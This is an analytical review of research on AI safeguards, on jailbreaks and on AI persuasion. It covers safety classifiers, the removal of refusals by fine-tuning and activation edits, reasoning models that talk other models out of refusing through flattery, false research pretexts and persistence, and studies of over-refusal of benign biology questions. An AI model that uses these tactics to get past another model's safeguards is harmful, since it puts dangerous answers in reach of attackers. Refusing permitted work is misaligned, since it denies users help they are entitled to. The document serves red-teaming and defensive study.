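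The biosecurity group SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's newest model with different safeguards before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much classifiers can matter. In a test about evading screening, an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests, while every version with the full safeguards refused all of them.

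Earlier OpenAI models had been better at refusing without the classifiers, so this weakness was new. Testing only the finished product would have missed it. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. Before the model's release on 17 November, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still had a publicly known weakness from the previous model.

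#### Accounts and access

Providers monitor accounts for patterns across a user's requests. An attacker may need dozens of attempts to get one useful answer, and each failure gives the provider another chance to notice and suspend the account. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects a monitored service more than it protects a model that allows unlimited private attempts. Customers lose some privacy, because the provider has to examine what they write.

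Providers that can check who their customers are can also give some users, such as virologists, answers that they withhold from others, such as students. SecureBio's biology benchmark, BioTIER, sorts its 542 prompts into topics that models should restrict, topics that should be open to verified researchers, and topics that everyone should be able to ask about.

Providers also need to limit fine-tuning on customers' own examples. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that harmful fine-tuning could remove safeguards from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight R1 model. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a closed provider can screen the training examples or stop offering fine-tuning.

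#### The cost to legitimate users

Stronger safeguards can also block useful work. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign biology prompts in October and 57% in early November, while most scores for other models hardly changed.

The increase also means that a refusal rate in a launch document can soon be out of date. Providers can change a hosted model's behaviour at any time to correct dangerous answers or excessive caution, so researchers have to repeat their tests to know how the model currently responds to users.

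### Why open weights let users remove safeguards

Someone who downloads a model's parameters can run it without the provider's classifiers, and the developer has no account to monitor or suspend. The developer also cannot recall or update copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek and Moonshot could add classifiers to their own services, but this would protect only the people and systems that use those services.

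A downloaded model necessarily comes with only the safeguards built into its parameters, and whoever downloads it can change those parameters. Fine-tuning can train refusal away, and Arditi and colleagues showed that suppressing one direction in the model's activations can do much the same. However, CTC at West Point, the US military academy's counterterrorism centre, writes that removing refusal from the largest models is uncertain and in many cases makes them perform worse. A jailbreak can avoid this loss of performance, as FAR.AI found with V4-Pro.

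Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can measure what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. This test is more relevant to an open release than a refusal rate because it doesn't depend on the safeguards staying in place. However, attackers might later develop better training methods that make the model more dangerous than the test showed.

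### The case for open release

Open-weight models have benefits that closed models can't fully match. An organization can adapt one to a particular task and run it on its own machines, without sending confidential data to another company. Researchers have also learned much of what they know about refusal by studying these models' activations.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is reasonable, but attackers can use the same skill to find weaknesses, so the net effect on security depends partly on whether attackers or defenders use it first and how quickly defenders can make repairs.

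#### Removing the knowledge instead

Moonshot tried to reduce this danger while keeping the benefits of open release. It removed cyber-related data from the material used to develop K3.1 Pro, including its reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept general programming data. This is meant to make the model less capable of cyber tasks, whereas safety training only teaches it to refuse them, so a jailbreak should give an attacker less help. Restoring the missing skill would require suitable data and enough computing power to retrain a very large model.

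Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The reduction is modest, and K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the results when they were announced, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

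The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the model on three simulated computer networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June 2026, although neither completed the hardest network. No earlier open-weight model had reached this level. In an earlier evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

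The data removal had a limited effect, likely for at least two reasons. First, general programming ability is useful for hacking, and K3.1 Pro is strong at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Second, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the new model probably kept some of what K3 had learned about security.

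In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on offensive cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The new result roughly fits that estimate. AISI treats the gap as warning time before a capability becomes available without a closed developer's safeguards, which gives defenders a few months to find and fix weaknesses.

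## Reasoning models that talk other models out of refusing

FAR.AI's testers had to prepare each of their attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A reasoning model can do much of that work by talking another model out of refusing. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports that four reasoning models between them obtained detailed harmful answers to 97.14% of the requests in the test. An expanded version appeared in *Nature Communications* the following February (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026).

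"Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents" warns of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models undo the safety training of earlier ones. Its experiment shows that off-the-shelf models can talk other models out of refusing with little human help. But the paper's headline figure is a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds, and later research supports only part of the warning.

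### How the experiment worked

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each talked to nine targets, a mix of reasoning models and ordinary chat models widely used in 2025. The researchers used Grok 3 to write 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, poison and weapons, and checked them by hand.

An attacker received one request as its goal, along with suggested persuasive tactics and instructions for handling refusals. It then ran a ten-turn conversation with the target without human involvement. The target could see the whole conversation but not the attacker's instructions or chain of thought.

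This produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 answers. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every answer from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. As a control, the researchers also put the 70 requests to each target directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most answers scoring 5 in this control, three out of 70 (4.28%).

### What the 97.14% counts

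In the headline result, 68 of 70 requests succeeded. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 attacker–target pairs produced a top-scoring answer at any point in its ten turns. This fairly measures whether someone with access to all these models could get an answer from at least one of them, but not how likely a particular attack is to work.

If each of 36 independent attempts had a 9.4% chance of working, there would be a 97.1% chance that at least one succeeded. The headline success rate of 97.1% is therefore compatible with more than nine in ten conversations failing. The real average success rate per conversation was probably higher than 9.4%, because the successes were concentrated among the weaker targets.

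The results for individual models are more informative, although they also count the best of several conversations:

| Model | Role | Requests with a top-scoring answer | Share of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 | 90% |
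| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 | 2.86% |

An attacker's figure counts a success against any of nine targets, and a target's figure counts a success by any of four attackers. Successes for the seven targets in the table total 255, each requiring at least one successful conversation, so at least 10% of the 2,520 conversations reached the top score.

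The rates are much lower when each answer is counted separately. The share of answers with the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. These figures understate how effective the attacks were, because the opening messages of a gradual attack aren't meant to draw out harmful answers, and some attackers stopped once they had succeeded. The share of whole conversations in which the attack succeeded would be the best measure of the risk to a particular model.

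Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the hardest target to persuade, but when the researchers asked for the harmful material directly, its answers had the third-highest average harm score of the nine targets, at 0.457. As in FAR.AI's tests, a model's response to direct requests was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks.

### Why some attackers failed or stopped

Qwen3 235B often told the target model what it was going to ask or explained its strategy, although its instructions forbade this. It also sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Targets refused in about 32% of their answers to Qwen3, compared with 13% to Gemini.

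DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped asking for harmful material once the jailbreak had succeeded. Sometimes it recognized the jailbreak and withdrew on ethical grounds, and sometimes it summarized what the target had written. Gemini tended to thank the target and ask nothing more. R1's safety training did have an effect, but only after the target had produced the harmful answer.

Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for more detail. Its average harm score over all turns was 2.19, above R1's 1.85, although R1 succeeded on slightly more requests. An attacker's results depend on persistence as well as skill.

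### The tactics the attackers used

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the persuasive tactics in the attackers' messages, using ten categories that the researchers developed mainly by reading a sample of conversations. A message could have several labels. Flattery and other attempts to build rapport appeared in 84.75% of messages, a claimed educational or research purpose in 68.56%, a hypothetical framing in 65.67%, and dense technical language in 44.42%. The claimed purposes resemble the excuses that models invent for users during self-jailbreaking.

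Most of these tactics came from the researchers' instructions, and the attackers added little of their own. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The attackers were therefore autonomous in conducting the conversations but less so in strategy, much of which came from people. Still, a single set of instructions, written once, worked across many requests and targets.

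How often a tactic appeared doesn't show whether it worked. The totals include failed conversations, and the researchers did not remove one tactic at a time to see what changed. They also did not test an attacker that simply repeated the request for ten turns, so the experiment can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of persistence.

### How far to trust the judges

The three judges' scores had an average intraclass correlation of 0.883. This measures how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between the answers instead of differences between the judges, and 1 is perfect. A stricter measure, Cohen's kappa, averaged only 0.516. It is defined as

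κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so two judges who agree on 80% of answers, when chance alone would produce 60%, have a kappa of 0.5. In its basic form, kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a plain disagreement, while the intraclass correlation treats them as close. The judges evidently agreed on roughly how harmful an answer was but often differed on the exact score, and the success rates depend on the line between 4 and 5.

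The three researchers also scored 100 randomly chosen answers, and their averages closely matched the models' (0.925 on the intraclass measure). But if between 2% and 8% of answers reached the top score, a random 100 would include only about two to eight top-scoring answers, so the check is good evidence for the average harm scores but weaker evidence for the success rates. Hagendorff and colleagues also say they could not confirm whether most of the harmful instructions would work.

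### Did the attackers need to reason?

The 2025 version tested only reasoning models as attackers. For the journal version, Hagendorff and colleagues added a non-reasoning attacker, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it the same instructions and ten of the requests. Only four of the 900 answers it drew from the targets reached the top score, and the researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

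DeepSeek-V3 is a sensible choice because DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model, but the result doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. V3 obtained answers with an average harm score of 0.885, higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, which can reason. The researchers had also refined their instructions for reasoning models through extensive testing, so V3 might have done better with instructions written for it.

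Ordinary chat models can also be effective attackers when people give them more structure. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used 22 such models as attackers, guided at each step by established methods, and many of the models succeeded often. Reasoning may therefore reduce how much of the attack people have to design, without being necessary.

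The journal version also tested a defence. The researchers added a fixed instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if the conversation had moved towards harm. With R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages then produced a top-scoring answer. The researchers did not measure over-refusal, which rose when Ri and colleagues tested a similar reminder.

### Alignment regression

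In 2025 Hagendorff and colleagues described alignment regression as the danger that each new generation of reasoning models could wear down the safeguards of older, non-reasoning models. The journal version extends the claim to earlier and less capable models in general, and warns that this could weaken safety across the "model ecosystem".

Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the four attackers were all current models in 2025. A proper test would run attackers of increasing ability against the same targets, then measure whether newer targets resist better.

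Panfilov and colleagues did something close to this with more than 600 attacker–target pairs. They first removed the attackers' safety training, so that differences in willingness would not distort the results. More capable attackers succeeded more often, but more capable targets were also harder to attack. What mattered most was the gap between the two. Their typical trend line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79

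where a and t are the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The success rate allows up to 25 attempts at each request. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 62%, the formula predicts success with about 68% of requests. With the scores reversed, it predicts 9%, and with equal scores 31%.

This supports the narrower version of alignment regression. An unchanged model becomes easier to attack as better attackers appear, which is a particular problem for downloaded copies that nobody updates. But newer models are also harder to attack, so the trend is no reason to expect safety to decline overall.

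A target's robustness depends on more than its capability. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their test scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. Llama 2 also had a reputation for refusing harmless requests, so some of that robustness may have made the model less useful.

#### Do newer targets resist?

Results from 2026 suggest that reasoning models can often talk other models out of refusing, though not reliably. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had models press each other over five turns to write persuasive essays against an established consensus, such as denials of climate change. The target's generation mattered much more than its size. Claude Opus 4.7, as the attacker, obtained an essay in 40% of conversations with Qwen3.5-397B and 48% with the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, compared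 with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B, an older model.

Bigger attackers were not much better either. Three Qwen3.5 attackers with 4, 35 and 397 billion parameters all had success rates of 27–28% against the same target. However, the attackers sometimes refused to make the harmful request themselves. None of the three would ask for an essay denying the Holocaust, for example, so their success rates again reflect both their skill and their willingness to try.

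Among the three newest targets, Opus 4.7 wrote an essay in 51% of conversations, Qwen3.5-397B in 24% and Grok 4.20 in 11%. Opus wrote the essay in its first reply 17% of the time, so its figure doesn't measure only persuasion. It also often insisted on adding a note that the essay was one-sided. These essays are less harmful than weapons instructions, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.7 is less safe than Claude 4 Sonnet was in the earlier experiment.

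*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares releases more closely. An attacking model rewrote 7,826 harmful requests using persuasive framing and sent each one once to three Anthropic models, without seeing their replies. In a separate method, the attacker used the target's replies to search for better wording. A result counted only if at least four of five judges found it harmful.

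| Target, oldest first | Success with one persuasive message | Success with adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% |

Resistance to persuasion improved greatly and then fell in the next release. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase in successful attacks, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. But a stronger attacker should have helped with both methods, and the increase was much larger for persuasion. Developers evidently can't assume that an update preserves the previous model's resistance.

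### Human persuasion tactics

Treating a jailbreak as persuasion predates reasoning models. For *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed persuasion techniques from social science and had a model use them to rewrite harmful requests. They reported success rates above 92% against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the more advanced models were easier to persuade. Franco's single-message test used the same approach but allowed one try per request, so the much lower rates in 2026 reflect both better defences and a harder test for the attacker.

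*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of persuasion more carefully by matching each persuasive prompt with a similarly worded control that lacked the tactic. It tested seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including authority, liking and scarcity, on GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. One of the requests was to insult the user, which poses little danger.

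The team's larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, using only requests for help making regulated drugs. Across 126,000 conversations, the persuasion principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant for 19 of them. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, which means getting the model to agree to a smaller request first.

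The average increase applies to borderline cases, because the team chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Wording also mattered without persuasion. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, depending on the persuasion principle they were paired with, which is a wider spread than the average effect of persuasion.

The smaller effect in the second study may not be due to reasoning. The models and requests also differed, and the team didn't compare the same models with and without reasoning. Models sometimes identified the persuasion attempt in their chains of thought, but the tactics still worked on average.

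#### When a tactic fails or backfires

Not every tactic that works on people works on language models. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one, which people are somewhat more likely to accept as a result. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested this on nine models with 60 requests for a negative opinion about some type of institution.

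Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the smaller requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 58.8% to 43.3%. The technique did not significantly raise any model's answer rate on requests drawn from public tests of model safety, and Opus 5 became less likely to answer them. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

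Jordan also tried opening with a harmless factual question. This lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points on average. A friendly opening therefore doesn't always help, which is another reason not to assume that rapport persuaded the targets just because the attackers often used it.

Persistence may matter more than persuasive tactics. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested how often eight models adopted an answer that a user kept pushing. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 13.2% for emotional appeals and 12.9% for fallacious arguments. When a model gave way, it usually did so after the first push. The study did not test refusals, so the result may not apply to jailbreaks. It still shows why an experiment on persuasion needs a control that applies the same pressure without the persuasive wording.

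### Social understanding or learned patterns?

Meincke and colleagues use the word "parahuman" for responses that resemble people's, but they don't claim that models have human experience or understanding. They think the most likely explanation is training. Text written by people contains many examples of people deferring to experts and returning favours, and human raters later reward answers that seem polite and cooperative. A model could learn from this which response usually follows a social cue without understanding why people behave that way.

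Jordan's findings fit this explanation reasonably well. If models had acquired a general human response to concessions, the same tactic should not help with one company's models and backfire with another's. Differences in later training could easily produce that split, but they could also change how a model with some social understanding behaves, so the findings don't rule out such understanding.

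An attacking model might need to work out what its target knows and wants in order to persuade it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenAI's o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. The model had to persuade a simple program to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts. The program had fixed preferences and changed its choice only in response to relevant new information, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect.

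When o3 had access to the program's preferences and knowledge, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 22% for human participants. When it had to find them out by asking questions, it did no better than chance, while people still did better than chance. Yet o3 was at least as persuasive as people when the target was human. It asked those targets few questions and gave them a lot of information.

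Moore and colleagues distinguish causal from associative theory of mind. A persuader with the causal kind understands how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and can plan what to find out and what to say. The associative kind only links cues to responses. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relied on the associative kind, which can be enough to persuade people.

The same explanation easily fits the jailbreak experiment. The attackers mostly used tactics from a list, and Qwen3 235B revealed its plans to the model it was supposed to mislead. But R1 and Grok 3 Mini may have done more than apply a list, since they had to respond to whatever the target wrote. Researchers could test this by giving targets different hidden reasons for refusing and checking whether an attacker discovers the reason and adapts to it. Success would be better evidence of social understanding than a high jailbreak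 rate, which flattery and persistence alone might produce.

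## The UK AI Security Institute's contests between AI and expert persuaders

OpenAI's o3 persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, without finding out much about what they wanted. Larger experiments by AISI and several universities suggest that other models persuade in much the same way. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI models against people who ranged from ordinary survey participants to world debating champions. The models were more persuasive than every group, but lost their lead over the best debaters when made to write as briefly and slowly as a person.

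It is much less certain that a chain of thought makes a model more persuasive. The studies with human targets did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, and the one experiment that made this comparison used other AI models as targets.

### How the contests worked

The project's four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. The team preregistered its main analyses for all four before collecting the data. The first three experiments measured political attitudes by asking participants to rate a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation, in which an AI discussed something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner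 was a person.

The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In these three experiments, all had instructions to argue with facts and evidence.

To test the AI against experts rather than randomly chosen people, the researchers recruited three groups of skilled persuaders. They found the first through a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people from the survey platform Prolific competed to change other participants' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth back. The second group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue for, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research. The third group was canvassers from a British fundraising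 firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and incentives | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
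| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The payment for each conversation depended on how well the persuader did relative to the AI, so the persuaders had a direct reason to try to beat it.

Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

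Even the best individual human persuaders do not seem to have been more persuasive than the AI. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any human persuader was 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9. The statistical model behind that estimate pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which reduces the effect of luck but could also understate real talent. Without this adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would produce if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

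### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by strengthening the debaters and weakening the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

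Coaching made the debaters write somewhat more like the AI, with 19% more words per message and 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which was not statistically significant. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

The other change was to the AI. Debaters had originally written about 54 words per message and taken around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers delayed some of the AI's replies to match human timing and told the models to write shorter messages. Since models follow word limits only loosely, the team recalculated the limit each day as

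new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the desired average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 57 words halfway through and the goal is 51, the new target is (51 − 28.5) / 0.5 = 45 words.

When limited to human length and speed, the AI had no lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

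#### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more checkable claims into a conversation. It made about 37 when unconstrained and 12 when constrained. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Constraining the AI lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned by nearly 12 points each, but ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven.

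The test that limited the AI to short, slow replies is good evidence that its lead depends on how much it can write in the time. It doesn't establish that claims are the reason, because such replies contain less of everything else too. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The debaters' figures slightly complicate the explanation based on the number of claims. Coaching raised their average by 1.6 claims per conversation, from about three to between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. In an analysis that included the constrained AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The debaters may therefore have been more persuasive per claim, but lost to the unconstrained AI because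 it made so many more.

### Real donations

The fourth experiment used money because participants lose nothing by changing a rating. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

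Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. The estimate for the canvassers is imprecise (1.5 to 11.6 pence), so the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain Claude's 14.7-pence lead.

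Donations are better evidence of influence on behaviour than answers on an attitude scale, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision. The canvassers were also typing to strangers online, which probably isn't how most of them had learned to raise money.

### Training, instructions, size and personalization

The 2026 contests used instructions that had worked best in an earlier project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It tested 19 models on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 participants in total, to find out what makes one AI more persuasive than another. Its design was similar to that of the contests, but it had no human persuaders.

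| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.3 points |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be persuasive" | 2.3 points |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 points |

The persuasion training in the table used a reward model, a second model trained on past conversations to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be. The persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. Training a model only to imitate successful conversations did not help significantly.

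The largest relative gain from training was 51%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from an effect of about 6 points to about 9 when a reward model selected its replies, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An actor with modest resources could do the same with a downloaded model and avoid any restrictions a commercial provider imposes. Instructions to use facts raised persuasion by 27%, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

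Larger models were more persuasive, but differences in ordinary commercial training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, although they were thought to be the same size. The researchers' trend line predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

#### Why personalization adds so little

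Hackenburg and colleagues tested a common fear about AI, that it will tailor its arguments to each person's weak points. They tried three ways of personalizing the arguments, using details such as age, party, ideology and the participant's own explanation of their view. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

Earlier studies had similar findings. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and untailored messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

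These results don't rule out stronger effects from richer data. A company with years of someone's private conversations would know far more about them than it could learn from a short questionnaire. A conversation already involves some tailoring, because the model can respond to the person's objections. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, although Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from interaction.

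### More persuasion, less accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually led them to make more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in one experiment, the figures were 56% and 70%.

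The researchers used their analysis to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average and contained about 22 claims each. Of these claims, 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand of MIT, one of the senior researchers, also rejects the idea that lies are more compelling than truth. A more likely explanation is that a model asked for many facts will include some false ones.

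That is only mildly reassuring, because participants didn't filter out the errors. In the 2026 contests, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally by choosing the most persuasive settings.

### How general is the AI advantage?

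AI's lead over human persuaders appears to be fairly new. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than 30-to-60-second campaign advertisements. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

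*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (March 2026) reported different results for newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments about the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. On the tuition question, conversations with AI raised the share of participants in favour by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they aren't comparable with shifts on AISI's 100-point scale. The contest was also uneven, because the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation and the video lasted a minute at most.

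The benchmark is harder to reconcile with AISI's advice about what works. Chen and colleagues copied the instruction to use facts and evidence and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, the effect with this instruction rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 10.4 to 13.7 for Grok 4, but fell from 20.4 to 11.0 for GPT-5.

The researchers then had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Urging the participant to take concrete action, such as contacting a representative, was most strongly associated with changes of opinion, and GPT-5 did this often when it had no instructions about facts. Citing named sources and numbers was not significantly associated with changes of opinion. These results don't establish that any strategy caused the changes, because a chatbot may suggest action after someone has begun to agree with it.

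The benchmark shows that telling a model to use more facts is an unreliable way to make it persuasive, and that at least one model can persuade well with something other than facts. This doesn't directly contradict the finding about volume, because the benchmark rated the use of sources and numbers rather than counting claims, and it covered only two issues.

### Does step-by-step reasoning make a model more persuasive?

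There is no good evidence yet that a long chain of thought makes an AI better at persuading people. In the 2026 contests, the AI usually replied in under a second, which leaves little time for long reasoning. So its lead over the debaters probably did not depend on such reasoning.

The March benchmark also used human participants, and its models differ in how much they reason. In its first experiment, the reasoning model Grok 4 and the ordinary chat model GPT-4.1 were about equally persuasive (18.8 and 19.0 points on tuition, 12.7 and 11.7 on the minimum wage). In the second experiment, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of four models, even though it had scored 50.7% on a very hard exam of expert knowledge and reasoning, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. Greater reasoning ability evidently doesn't guarantee greater persuasiveness. But the companies' training methods differ in other ways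 too, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

o3's success with human targets doesn't settle the question either, because Moore and colleagues compared it with human persuaders but not with a non-reasoning model. Its success could come from abilities that ordinary chat models also have.

#### Strategic persuasion between models

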